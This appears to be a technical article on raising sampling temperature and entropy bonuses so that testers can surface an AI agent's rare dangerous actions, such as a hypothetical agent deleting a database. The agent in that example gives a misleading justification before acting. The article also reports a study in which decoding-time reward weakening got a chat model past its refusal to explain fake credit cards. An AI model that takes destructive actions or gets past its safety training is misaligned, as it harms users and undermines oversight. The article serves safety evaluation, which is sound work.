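# Raising sampling temperature and entropy bonuses to find an agent's rare dangerous actions

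## What are temperature, entropy and an agent's rare actions?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it read files, run commands or send messages. Agents act partly at random, so the same agent can take different steps each time it attempts the same task. A few of the possible steps may be dangerous but so unlikely that ordinary testing tends to miss them. Two easy ways to see more of these steps are to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how random the agent is when it runs, and to add an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness during training. Both also produce nonsense, so a failure found with either method may reflect a problem in the agent people actually use, or only the added randomness.

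### From logits to a rollout

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a large Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, lists a vocabulary of about 160,000 of them. For any stretch of text the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token that could come next. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

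$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes new logits for the next token.

An imaginary agent whose user wants more free space on a server has just written "delete", and only three tokens could come next: "cache" with a logit of 4, "logs" with 2 and "database" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. A temperature above 1 flattens this distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding is a poor way to look for rare actions because, small numerical differences aside, every greedy run of the same task is identical.

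A model makes a tool call by generating tokens that give a tool's name and inputs in an agreed format. Software outside the model then runs the tool. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a set-up in which the developer's application does this and sends back the result, which becomes part of the text the model reads next. For Kimi K3, Moonshot AI requires developers to also send back the model's whole previous message, including its reasoning and tool calls. The loop repeats until the task ends. A rollout is one complete run, including all its tokens, tool calls and results.

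An agent's policy is the rule that gives each possible next action a probability. For a language-model agent, the policy consists of fixed weights and fixed sampling settings, so changing the temperature changes the policy even though the weights stay the same. The deployment temperature is the temperature at which the agent runs in real use, together with any rule for discarding unlikely tokens. A high-temperature rollout is one sampled above the deployment temperature. A tail action is one to which the deployed policy gives a very small but nonzero probability.

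The probability of an agent writing a particular action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose a destructive command has eight tokens, and the first has a probability of 1 in 1,000 while each of the other seven has a probability of 90%. The whole command then has a probability of about 1 in 2,100. It is rare mainly because its first token is rare. Once the agent has written that token, it has about a 48% chance of completing the command.

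Many systems also apply a truncation rule, which discards unlikely tokens before the draw and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Three of these rules matter here:

- Top-p keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to a chosen total $p$.
- Min-p keeps the tokens whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's.
- Top-nσ keeps the tokens whose logit lies within $n$ standard deviations of the highest logit.

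With top-p at 0.95, "cache" and "logs" together already reach 98.4%, so the cutoff removes "database" and its probability becomes exactly zero. At that setting, the agent will never delete the database at this step, however many times a tester runs it. The more important point for a tester is that sampling the same model without truncation can reveal an action that the deployed agent cannot take.

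### Entropy and the entropy bonus

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

If one token has all the probability, the entropy is zero. Three equally likely tokens have an entropy of about 1.10 (with natural logarithms), and the three tokens in the server example have 0.44.

Temperature also affects entropy through the text the model has already written. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) sampled a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on competition mathematics at temperatures from 0 to 1.2. The paper computed entropy from the unmodified logits, so the measurement excluded temperature's direct flattening of the distribution. Average entropy still rose with temperature, because higher temperatures put more unlikely tokens into the text and the model was then less certain how to continue it.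 This effect can build up over the many more steps of a long agent rollout.

An entropy bonus is a term added to the objective in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that rewards the policy for high entropy. Because it acts during training, it changes the agent's weights, whereas a tester can raise the temperature and reset it without altering them. An agent trained with the bonus to expose rare actions is therefore a different agent from the one developers would otherwise have shipped.

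### Why rare actions matter

If an agent takes a dangerous action with probability $p$ in each rollout, and the rollouts are independent, the chance of seeing the action at least once in $n$ rollouts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, a thousand test runs will miss the action about 90% of the time, and even 10,000 runs will miss it 37% of the time. A developer can therefore test the agent in good faith, never see the action, and release an agent that takes it, on average, 100 times in a million real uses.

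These proportions are realistic. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. The paper also found that many queries have a small chance, often below 1%, of producing a bad response. Some of these queries asked for instructions for making dangerous chemicals, which the model refused most of the time but occasionally provided.

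A test with no failures still puts a limit on the failure rate $p$. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which $n$ runs would have a 5% chance of producing no failures, so it solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the bound is 0.3%, which still allows about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

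The rule also helps check claims about temperature. Wu and colleagues were looking for rare correct answers, but the same arithmetic applies. On one problem, their model found a valid solution in 2 of 1,024 samples at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9, which they took as an example of a problem that is solvable at one temperature and not at another. However, zero in 1,024 allows a true rate of up to 0.29%, which is higher than the 0.20% observed at 0.7. If the true rate were 0.20% at both temperatures, 1,024 samples would all fail about one time in seven, so these counts don't establish that the problem is solvable at only one of them.

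Wu and colleagues have better evidence from the competition as a whole. At a temperature of 0.7, going from 1,024 to 13,312 samples per question solved no new questions, whereas spreading samples over several temperatures raised the share of questions solved by 6.67 percentage points. The larger sample at first seemed to solve more, but when the researchers had another model check the reasoning, the extra successes turned out to be lucky guesses at the final number. Anyone who collects rare events from a very large sample has to expect some false positives.

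To have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 action, a tester needs about 30,000 rollouts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, a rollout that writes 100,000 tokens costs $4, and 30,000 rollouts cost $120,000, excluding input charges. High-temperature testing is attractive only because it could reduce this cost. If a change to the sampling raised the action's rate to 1 in 100, the tester would need only about 300 rollouts, which would cost $1,200.

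All of this assumes that every rollout has the same $p$. Real tasks differ, and Jones and colleagues use the more general formula

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the behavior on query $i$. The difference has practical consequences. Imagine two agents that each fail once in 10,000 uses on average. One has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing on every task. The other fails every time on one task in 10,000 and never on the rest. Running a single task 30,000 times will probably expose the first agent, and will almost certainly show nothing about the second. Extra randomness can help with the first kind of failure. The second calls for a wider range of tasks, because on the task where that agent fails, failing is the most likely thing it does.

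Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk in a deployment often comes from the few queries most likely to elicit the dangerous behavior, so real systems probably fall somewhere between these two. The rule of three also covers only the mix of tasks in the test, so a thousand clean runs on file management put no limit on how often the agent acts dangerously with a payment system.

### The temperatures agents run at now

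Developers have largely settled on a temperature of 1, and several have stopped letting callers change it. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommended keeping the default of 1.0 and warned that lower values could cause looping or worse performance. On July 21, 2026, Google deprecated the temperature, top-p and top-k settings in its Gemini interface (top-k limits sampling to a fixed number of the most likely tokens). It now lists all three as unsupported for its latest general-use Gemini models.

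The other large American developers have done much the same. Anthropic tells callers of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values produce an error. OpenAI tells callers of its GPT-6 models to remove temperature and top-p unless reasoning is switched off, which isn't possible in GPT-6 Astra. It is possible in some of the smaller GPT-6 models, but most people don't deploy agents with reasoning off. OpenAI's instruction also covers log-probabilities, which an outsider could use to work out how likely an action was. The restriction on temperature is older than GPT-6. In a forum thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user posted the error message from trying a temperature of 0.1 on gpt-5-nano. According to the message, the model supported only the default value of 1.

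Even where the temperature setting is still available, it may not go high enough. For Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, AWS's *Request and Response* lists a default temperature of 1 and a permitted range from 0 to 1, so a caller can use it to make the agent more predictable than its default but not less.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' models, ignores any temperature a caller sends to Claude 5 Sonnet, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. The request still succeeds, so a tester could ask for a temperature of 1.5, collect a thousand rollouts, and mistakenly report samples taken at the default temperature as high-temperature results. To avoid this, a tester can first check that raising the temperature makes the outputs more varied.

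Whoever runs a model with downloadable weights controls the sampling, so none of these limits apply. Moonshot AI ran its published tests of Kimi K3 at a temperature of 1.0, with top-p at 0.95 for single-step questions and 1.0 for agentic tasks. A top-p of 1.0 discards nothing, so every low-probability action remained possible in the agentic tests. These are evaluation settings, not advice to users, but they fit the pattern elsewhere.

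The worked examples below therefore use a deployment temperature of 1 with no truncation. For the newest closed models, this is an assumption based on the published defaults of earlier ones. High-temperature testing of those models is now mostly a job for their developers, or for outsiders they give special access.

### Detection, frequency and form

Suppose a tester runs the server agent 1,000 times at a temperature of 1.5, and the agent deletes the database in three of the runs. This raises three questions, and a method that does well on one can do badly on another.

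In this example, the method found a failure. The tester now knows that this model, with these tools, can produce a command that destroys the data. The tester can remove the agent's permission to delete databases without knowing anything more.

A failure rate of 3 in 1,000 at a temperature of 1.5 doesn't show how often the failure happens at a temperature of 1. The rate there could be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion, and a developer deciding whether to release the agent needs to know which.

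The three runs may not show the form the failure would take in deployment. In those runs, the agent may have garbled a file path and deleted the database by accident. The deployed agent might instead write a coherent argument that the database is an unused copy, and then delete it. A monitor built to catch garbled paths would miss that.

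## What does raising the temperature do to the probability of a rare action?

A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, and the rarest tokens gain the most proportionally. This helps a tester only up to a point, because far more of a model's rare tokens are nonsense than begin a dangerous action. The nonsense tokens limit how much a single token's probability can rise. If an action comes after a long stretch of coherent work, they can disrupt that work and make the action rarer than it was at the deployment temperature.

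### The odds rule

Softmax gives token $i$ a probability proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$. Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the denominator, which leaves

$$\frac{p_i(T)}{p_j(T)} = e^{(z_i-z_j)/T} = \left(\frac{p_i(1)}{p_j(1)}\right)^{1/T}$$

The ratio of two tokens' probabilities at temperature $T$ is therefore their ratio at temperature 1, raised to the power $1/T$. In the server example, "cache" is about 55 times as likely as "database" at a temperature of 1 and 7.4 times as likely at 2. The probability of "database" rises from 1.6% to 9.0%. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, describe the same rule as raising every probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescaling the results to add up to 1. This operation, called tempering, needs only the probabilities, not the logits.

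Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases an unlikely token's probability relative to the most likely token. The increase is about 22-fold if the token was 10,000 times less likely, and 1,000-fold if it was a billion times less likely. It doesn't depend on what the tokens mean.

An advantage of raising the temperature is that it changes the next-token distribution as little as possible for a given amount of added randomness. Mattei and Loureiro recount an old result that, of all the distributions with a given entropy, the tempered one has the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another by averaging the log ratio of their probabilities under the first.

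Raising the temperature also loosens top-p truncation if the software applies the temperature before truncating. With top-p at 0.95, the server agent could never write "database" at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, "cache" and "logs" together have only 91% of the probability, so the same top-p setting lets "database" back in. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three common programs for running open models (Hugging Face, vLLM and SGLang) apply the temperature first by default, while llama.cpp truncates first.

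### One dangerous token and 100,000 nonsense tokens

Suppose that at some step a safe token has nearly all the probability, a dangerous token has 1 in 10,000, and 100,000 nonsense tokens have 1 in a billion each. Together the nonsense tokens also have 1 in 10,000. Relative to a weight of about 1 for the safe token, the odds rule gives these weights at temperature $T$:

$$d = 10^{-4/T}, \qquad n = 10^5 \times 10^{-9/T}$$

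Here $d$ is the dangerous token's weight and $n$ is the nonsense tokens' combined weight. At 1.5, $d$ is 0.00215 and $n$ is 0.1. The three weights add up to about 1.102, and dividing by that total gives the dangerous token 0.20% and the nonsense 9%. The same calculation at other temperatures gives:

| Temperature | Dangerous token | All nonsense tokens | Dangerous share of everything except the safe token |
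|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010% | 0.01% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 0.046% | 0.3% | 13% |
| 1.5 | 0.20% | 9% | 2% |
| 1.7 | 0.29% | 34% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 0.24% | 76% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 0.046% | 99% | 0.05% |

Raising the temperature increases the dangerous token's probability by up to about 30-fold, near a temperature of 1.77. Above that, the probability falls, and at 3 it is no higher than at 1.2. Each nonsense token is still much less likely than the dangerous one, but there are 100,000 of them, and their combined probability reduces the dangerous token's share.

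The last column matters to anyone who has to read the results, because half of the unusual tokens are dangerous at a temperature of 1, but only one in 50 is at 1.5. *Before and After Temperature* (2026), a paper on creative writing by language models, uses the term "mass leakage" for probability that shifts from originally plausible tokens to the tail as the temperature rises.

Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, gives a general condition for the turning point. Let $s$ be an output's score (its logit) and $C$ the set of outputs of interest. Then

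$$\frac{d}{dT}\ln p_C(T) = \frac{\text{average } s - \text{average } s \text{ within } C}{T^2}$$

Raising the temperature makes a token more likely only while its score is below the current average score, weighted by probability. In powers of ten, the safe token here scores 0, the dangerous one −4 and each nonsense token −9. At a temperature of 1 the average is almost 0, so raising the temperature makes the dangerous token more likely. The average falls as the nonsense tokens gain probability, and it reaches −4 when they hold about 44% of the total. Beyond that point the dangerous token's score is above the average, and raising the temperature further makes it less likely.

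Real models show the same rise and fall. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested four open models on questions about coding, mathematics and other people's beliefs, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. If greedy decoding failed on a question, then as the temperature increased, the success rate nearly always rose to a single peak and fell toward zero. Harder questions had a narrower range of temperatures that gave at least half the peak rate, although the range narrowed only logarithmically.

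Jeong cites an early study of the code-writing model Codex in which the best temperature for getting at least one correct program in 100 attempts was about 0.8. The arithmetic is the same for a rare dangerous action as for a rare correct answer, but the temperature that makes the dangerous action most likely may be different, and it needn't be above the deployment temperature.

### When the dangerous token comes after coherent work

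An agent rarely starts with its most dangerous action. It reads files, reasons and writes commands first. Suppose the dangerous token can appear only after 100 coherent tokens, that every step has the same nonsense tail, and that one nonsense token ruins the rollout. The probability of the whole event is then

$$P(T) \approx \left(\frac{1}{1+n}\right)^{100} \times \frac{d}{1+d+n}$$

At a temperature of 1.2, the agent has a 73% chance of getting through the 100 tokens, and the dangerous token is 4.6 times as likely as at a temperature of 1. The whole event becomes about 3.4 times as likely, which is close to the largest increase possible at any temperature here. At 1.5, the dangerous token is 20 times as likely, but the chance of getting through the 100 tokens is only about 1 in 14,000, so the event is about 700 times rarer than at 1. At about 1.36, the two effects cancel and the event is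 as likely as at 1.

Raising the temperature helps less in longer rollouts. When a rollout must stay coherent for 1,000 tokens, the best temperature falls to about 1.08 and the gain falls to 1.4-fold, which would help a tester little.

These results depend heavily on how thick the nonsense tail is. The next table compares the original tail with one in which each nonsense token has a probability of 1 in a trillion.

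| Temperature | Change in the event's probability, original tail | Change with the thinner tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.2 times as likely | 2.3 times as likely |
| 1.2 | 3.4 times as likely | 4.6 times as likely |
| 1.35 | 1.3 times as likely | 11 times as likely |
| 1.5 | 700 times rarer | 19 times as likely |
| 1.7 | practically never happens | 18 times as likely |
| 2 | practically never happens | 150 times rarer |

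With the thinner tail, the best temperature is about 1.6 and the gain about 23-fold. The event still collapses, but at a higher temperature.

Measurements of real logits suggest that both tails occur. In *Top-nσ*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that most of a model's logits form a bell curve of background noise, with the top logit more than 10 standard deviations above the average. They give 1.9 as a typical standard deviation. At that value, a nonsense token with a probability of 1 in a billion sits about 11 standard deviations below the top, and one at 1 in a trillion sits 14 or 15 below. The top logit's distance from the average varied a lot from step to step and was larger when the model was confident, so the thick tail describes uncertain steps fairly well and the thin tail describes confident ones. If only 10 of the 100 coherent steps have the thick tail and the other 90 the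 thin one, the event becomes about 7 times as likely at temperature 1.5, instead of 700 times rarer.

The measurements by Roush and colleagues look less encouraging. Across ten models, the median number of tokens top-p needed to cover 90% of the probability rose from 2 at a temperature of 1 to about 90,000 at a temperature of 2, close to the figure of about 87,000 in the thick-tailed example. However, they took these counts while the models were writing at each temperature, and by 2 the text was already incoherent, which makes a model less certain about everything that follows. Their count at a single fixed point in one story avoids this problem, and there the pool still grew from 4 tokens to 51,845. But the model had several reasonable words to choose from at that point, so the result is weak evidence about steps where a model is confident.

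The assumption that one nonsense token ruins a rollout is probably too harsh. With the thick tail, a rollout of 100,000 tokens would contain about ten nonsense tokens even at a temperature of 1. Moonshot AI ran its agentic tests of Kimi K3 at that temperature with no truncation, and agents that broke at every nonsense token would be of little use on long tasks. Either the typical tail is thinner or agents often recover, and both would raise the best temperature. But recovery has limits, since coding agents using top-p solved nothing at a temperature of 2 in tests by Roush and colleagues.

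The example also assumes that the dangerous token has the same probability whatever the agent wrote before it. In a real rollout, an unusual but coherent early choice, such as deciding that a folder is an unused copy, could make a later deletion much more likely. A higher temperature produces more of these early choices, and the formula doesn't include that increase. It also doesn't include a decrease that occurs because a higher temperature makes the likely tokens in a dangerous command less likely. In the earlier eight-token command, each 90% token might have a single alternative at 10%. At a temperature of 1.5, the 1-in-1,000 opening token would then become 10 times as likely but the full command only about 5 times, even if none of the alternatives were nonsense.

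A tester could try to remove the tail of unlikely tokens while keeping the dangerous one. Roush and colleagues tested a similar method, choosing the permitted tokens at a temperature of 1 and then raising the temperature among those tokens only. With min-p and two other strict rules, text quality held up to a temperature of 3. Flattening the probabilities of the original tokens did no visible harm, so the damage came from the extra tokens that the higher temperature had let in.

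Strict rules also remove rare dangerous tokens. Min-p at 0.1, the setting in that experiment, discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the top token, and the dangerous token here is 10,000 times less likely. In this example, a cutoff at one in a million would keep the dangerous token and drop all the nonsense. At a temperature of 2, the dangerous token's probability would then reach about 1%, however many coherent tokens came before it. But in real vocabularies, some tokens at 1 in 100,000 are nonsense and others begin a coherent action, so any cutoff loses some of what the tester is looking for.

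Nobody can calculate the best temperature in advance, because the tail, the length of the rollout and the agent's ability to recover all vary. For a single task, the same temperature is best for any number of rollouts $k$ because, as Jeong notes, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts always rises with the chance of success in each. Across a mix of tasks, the best single temperature can rise or fall as the number of attempts grows.

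Testers can spread the rollouts over several temperatures, as Wu and colleagues did. Orly and colleagues calculated that the best possible spread beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts. Choosing a single temperature to suit the number of attempts recovered much of that gain. An even spread did slightly worse than a well-tuned single temperature, but it needed no tuning, which suits a tester who has never seen the failure and so has nothing to tune on.

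### Tempering tokens and tempering whole rollouts

It is tempting to think of a high-temperature rollout as a draw from a flattened distribution over whole rollouts. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call the equivalent belief about low temperatures a common misconception, and the same algebra rules it out for high ones. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of rollout $x$ at a temperature of 1. Software tempers each token separately, and at every step it has to rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. As *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out, the result is

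$$p_{\text{token}}(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\prod_t Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_v p(v \mid x_{<t})^{1/T}$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before step $t$ and the sum runs over every possible next token $v$. Tempering whole rollouts would divide by one constant instead:

$$p_{\text{rollout}}(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{Z}$$

The two agree only if the product of the $Z_t$ is the same for every rollout. Above a temperature of 1, $Z_t$ is close to 1 when the model is nearly certain of the next token and larger when many tokens are possible. Token-level tempering therefore gives relatively less probability to rollouts with many uncertain steps. These factors are also part of the importance weights that a tester would need to correct the samples.

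Token-level and rollout-level tempering can give a rare action very different probabilities. For example, an agent might write "delete" with a probability of 1% and "list" with 99%, where "delete" has one possible continuation and "list" has 100 equally likely ones. At a temperature of 2, token-level tempering raises "delete" to 9.1%. Rollout-level tempering leaves it at 1.0%, because the single "delete" rollout is already about as likely as each "list" rollout, so tempering barely changes their relative probabilities. If "delete" has the 100 continuations and "list" has one, token-level tempering still gives 9.1%, but rollout-level tempering gives 50%.

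Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, derived the exact gap for any two next tokens $a$ and $b$. They state it for low temperatures, but the derivation also works above 1:

$$\frac{\text{odds of } a \text{ against } b,\ \text{rollout-level}}{\text{odds of } a \text{ against } b,\ \text{token-level}} = e^{(1-1/T)(H_a-H_b)}$$

$H_a$ and $H_b$ are the Rényi entropies, of order $1/T$, of everything that could follow each token. Rényi entropy is a variant of ordinary entropy, and for 100 equally likely continuations it is $\ln 100$. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) points out that the two kinds of tempering are the same on the last token, because nothing follows it.

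The two methods are also equivalent in the 100-token example if each step has the same distribution whatever came before, so switching to rollout-level tempering would not make the dangerous event any more likely. In a real model, switching could make things worse. Wu and colleagues found that the model they tested became less certain after unlikely tokens, leaving more possible continuations. At high temperatures, rollout-level tempering favors paths with many possible continuations, so it would probably produce even more nonsense.

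In practice, testers mostly have to apply temperature token by token, as the temperature setting in standard software always does. Tempering whole rollouts exactly requires the constant $Z$, a sum over every possible rollout. Karan and Du approximate rollout-level tempering by repeatedly regenerating part of a text and accepting or rejecting the new version, which takes far more computation than ordinary sampling.

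Raising the temperature for each token can reduce the randomness of whole outputs. Mattei and Loureiro built a two-token model in which total entropy falls as the temperature rises from roughly 0.1 to 0.5, because the model becomes less likely to choose the first token that leads to an uncertain second one. A tester would use temperatures above this range. Mattei and Loureiro leave open how much the effect matters for real language models.

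### Tempering a policy that has had safety training

Safety training is one reason a dangerous action may be rare, so a tester might hope that a higher temperature simply undoes it. Developers often train models to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. The objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference. For an output $y$ with reward $r(y)$, the ideal solution is

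$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Dangerous outputs earn a low reward, so the exponential works as a learned penalty on them. Tempering the whole distribution gives

$$\pi(y)^{1/T} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1/T}\, e^{r(y)/(\beta T)}$$

The penalty is now weaker, as if the developer had trained with $\beta T$ in place of $\beta$. But the reference, which keeps the model's output coherent, is also flatter. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) studies policies in which the two exponents can be set separately, whereas raising the temperature lowers both.

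To see the difference in the earlier example, suppose the reference model takes the dangerous action about 1 time in 100, and training cut this to 1 in 10,000 without changing the nonsense tail. Each output is a single token, so the two kinds of tempering are the same.

| Policy | Dangerous | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed, temperature 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Reward at half strength, reference unchanged | 0.1% | 0.01% |
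| Reference model | 1% | 0.01% |
| Deployed, temperature 2 | 0.24% | 76% |

At a temperature of 2, the dangerous action is 24 times as likely as before, but the policy produces mostly nonsense, unlike the deployed model or the reference. The tempered policy depends only on the deployed probabilities, so the last row would be the same if training had never changed the action's probability and the reference had also taken it 1 time in 10,000. A rise at high temperature therefore can't show whether safety training was suppressing the action.

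Weakening the penalty alone takes a different operation and requires access to the reference model. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, approximate it by mixing the two models' logits at each step:

$$\lambda z_{\text{trained}} + (1-\lambda) z_{\text{ref}}$$

Setting $\lambda$ to $1/T$ weakens the reward by the same factor as sampling at temperature $T$. Temperature sampling keeps the $\lambda z_{\text{trained}}$ term but leaves out the reference term, which is equivalent to mixing the trained model with one that gives every token the same probability. Liu and colleagues asked Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, how to make a fake credit card. The trained model refused and warned of legal consequences. With $\lambda$ at one sixth, it said it didn't condone crime and then offered a general overview in fluent English. Weakening the reward by the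 same factor with temperature alone would require a temperature of 6.

The formulas in this comparison describe a policy at the training optimum, which real training only approximates. The odds rule doesn't depend on reaching that optimum, because it applies to whatever probabilities the deployed model has.

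## At what temperature does an agent stop working?

The temperature at which an agent stops working depends on the model and the truncation rule. In one large set of tests, coding agents with no truncation worked normally at a temperature of 1 and fixed nothing at 1.5. Strict truncation rules kept the same agents working at 2, but only by removing the unlikely tokens that a tester raises the temperature to sample.

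### Coding agents at 1, 1.5 and 2

Roush and colleagues tested 29 open-weight models with 1 billion to 122 billion parameters on writing, reasoning and agentic coding. The coding tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from GitHub. An agent runs commands and edits files over tens to hundreds of steps, and it resolves a bug only if its final patch passes the project's tests.

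The tests included two rules that are new here, top-H and p-less. Top-H keeps the most likely tokens until the entropy of the kept set reaches a chosen share of the full distribution's entropy. P-less keeps every token whose probability is at least the chance that two random draws from the distribution give the same token. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small Chinese model, on 100 issues. The token counts are per-step medians from stories written by ten other models.

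| Rule | Tokens kept at 1 | Tokens kept at 2 | Resolved at 1 | Resolved at 1.5 | Resolved at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | all | all | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-k (50) | about 50 | about 50 | 37% | 3% | 0% |
| Top-p (0.9) | 2 | about 90,000 | 36% | 1% | 0% |
| Top-H (0.4) | 1 | 54 | 33% | 25% | 0% |
| Min-p (0.1) | 1 | 14 | 35% | 50% | 16% |
| P-less | 1 | 21 | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Top-nσ (n = 1) | 1 | 1 | 36% | 45% | 51% |

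The choice of sampling rule hardly mattered at a temperature of 1, but at 2 it determined whether the agent worked at all. Roush and colleagues then drew 100 new issues and ran agents on them at a temperature of 2, using Qwen3.5 models with 9, 27 and 35 billion parameters. Agents using top-nσ resolved 46%, 62% and 53% of the issues, respectively, and agents using top-p or Top-H resolved none.

A separate test allowed up to 500 steps, which is closer to how people run agents in practice. The 9B agent with top-p resolved 46% of issues at a temperature of 1 and 0% at 1.5, and a repeat gave 38% and 2%. The larger models did somewhat better with top-p at 1.5. The 27B agent resolved 30%, down from 66% at a temperature of 1, and the 35B agent resolved 6%, down from 56%. Without truncation, all three resolved nothing at 1.5. This last result is the most relevant to an agent deployed without truncation,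 because its high-temperature rollouts would normally be sampled without truncation too.

Google's Gemma-4-31B was an exception, resolving about half of its issues at temperature 1.5 under every rule tested. Its probabilities stayed concentrated as the temperature rose, so top-p still kept a median of one token at 1.5, compared with tens of thousands for several other models. Roush and colleagues suspect this is due to a cap that Gemma places on its logits, but they didn't isolate its effect. If they are right, some models can be tested at much higher temperatures than others because of a design choice unrelated to safety.

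### How small errors end a long run

One stray character or broken quotation mark can make a shell command unusable. At a temperature of 1.5, Qwen3.5 agents using top-p wrote an average of 6.6 commands per run that the software couldn't parse. The average was 15 with top-k and 0.08 with top-nσ. At a temperature of 2, the test software cut off the agents using the looser sampling rules after 3 to 9 steps. If a dangerous action takes 20 steps to reach, a tester won't find it by doing more runs of that length.

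Roush and colleagues describe the failure as small sampling errors that accumulate. Each unsuitable token moves the text a little further from what the model handles well, until it can't recover. In their story-writing tests, this happened gradually with top-k sampling at temperature 1.5, where a judge model rated the openings 3.2 out of 10 and the endings 1.5. With top-p sampling at temperature 2, the text was incoherent from the first paragraph, so errors were too frequent for gradual accumulation to matter.

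*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of tool-using agents in Polish, found a similar pattern at a much lower temperature. It ran an 11-billion-parameter model on the same set of tasks six times at a temperature of 0.7. Four runs scored close to greedy decoding and two collapsed. The collapsed runs started normally, then a malformed tool call led to more malformed calls in later steps. Six runs are too few to say how common this is.

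The number of tokens a rule keeps explains much of the difference between rules. Across 133 combinations of settings and temperatures, Roush and colleagues found a correlation of −0.77 between the typical number kept and text quality, and no combination that kept more than roughly 100 tokens per step produced usable text. But the number kept can't explain all of the difference, since at temperature 2 P-less kept more tokens than min-p and its agents did three times as well.

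This is probably because P-less is much stricter when the model is confident. If the top token has 80% of the probability after tempering, P-less sets its cutoff at 64% or higher, so only that token survives. Min-p at 0.1 sets its cutoff at only 8%. Many of a coding agent's steps involve exact syntax, where only one token is right and keeping a second option does harm.

### Smaller increases in temperature

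These results don't show where between temperatures 1 and 1.5 an agent sampled without truncation stops working. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that cover the lower part of that range. In one part of the exercise, government AI safety institutes and similar bodies from several countries gave two unnamed open-weight models hacking puzzles at temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15, with ten attempts per puzzle.

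Model E got worse as the temperature rose. On the easier of two sets of puzzles, its average score was 39% lower at a temperature of 1.15 than at 0.55. Model F barely changed. Model E ran with no truncation, while Model F ran with top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 64, and Seah and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference. They may be right, but they didn't swap the settings, so differences between the models themselves could also explain it.

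Model E also sent 142% more distinct tool messages at a temperature of 1.15 than at 0.55. Part of the increase may come from failed runs rather than wider exploration. In a related comparison, failed runs contained more than four times as many messages as successful ones, and a longer run has more chances to include something new. A new typing error also raises the count of distinct messages just as a new plan does.

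South Korea's institute separately ran a closed model on fraud and data-leak tasks at temperatures from 0 to 1 and found no significant change in how often the agent behaved safely. It didn't test temperatures above 1, so the result provides little evidence about high-temperature testing.

Models vary widely in how much question-answering accuracy they lose at higher temperatures. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open models without truncation at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. From 0.7 to 1.3, six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points on a multiple-choice test, and the other seven lost at most 10. The six fragile models lost points because they ran on until they hit the length limit or never stated an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers. Post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, also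 mattered, as two models built on the same base lost 38 and 19 points.

This gives testers an easy way to choose a temperature. La Rosa could identify the fragile models without grading any answers, just by counting outputs that hit the limit or broke the required format. With an agent, testers could similarly raise the temperature in small steps and stop when malformed tool calls start to become more frequent.

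### What min-p removes

With strict truncation, an agent can run at temperature 2 and still fix bugs. But strict truncation also discards rare dangerous tokens, which the higher temperature is meant to make more likely.

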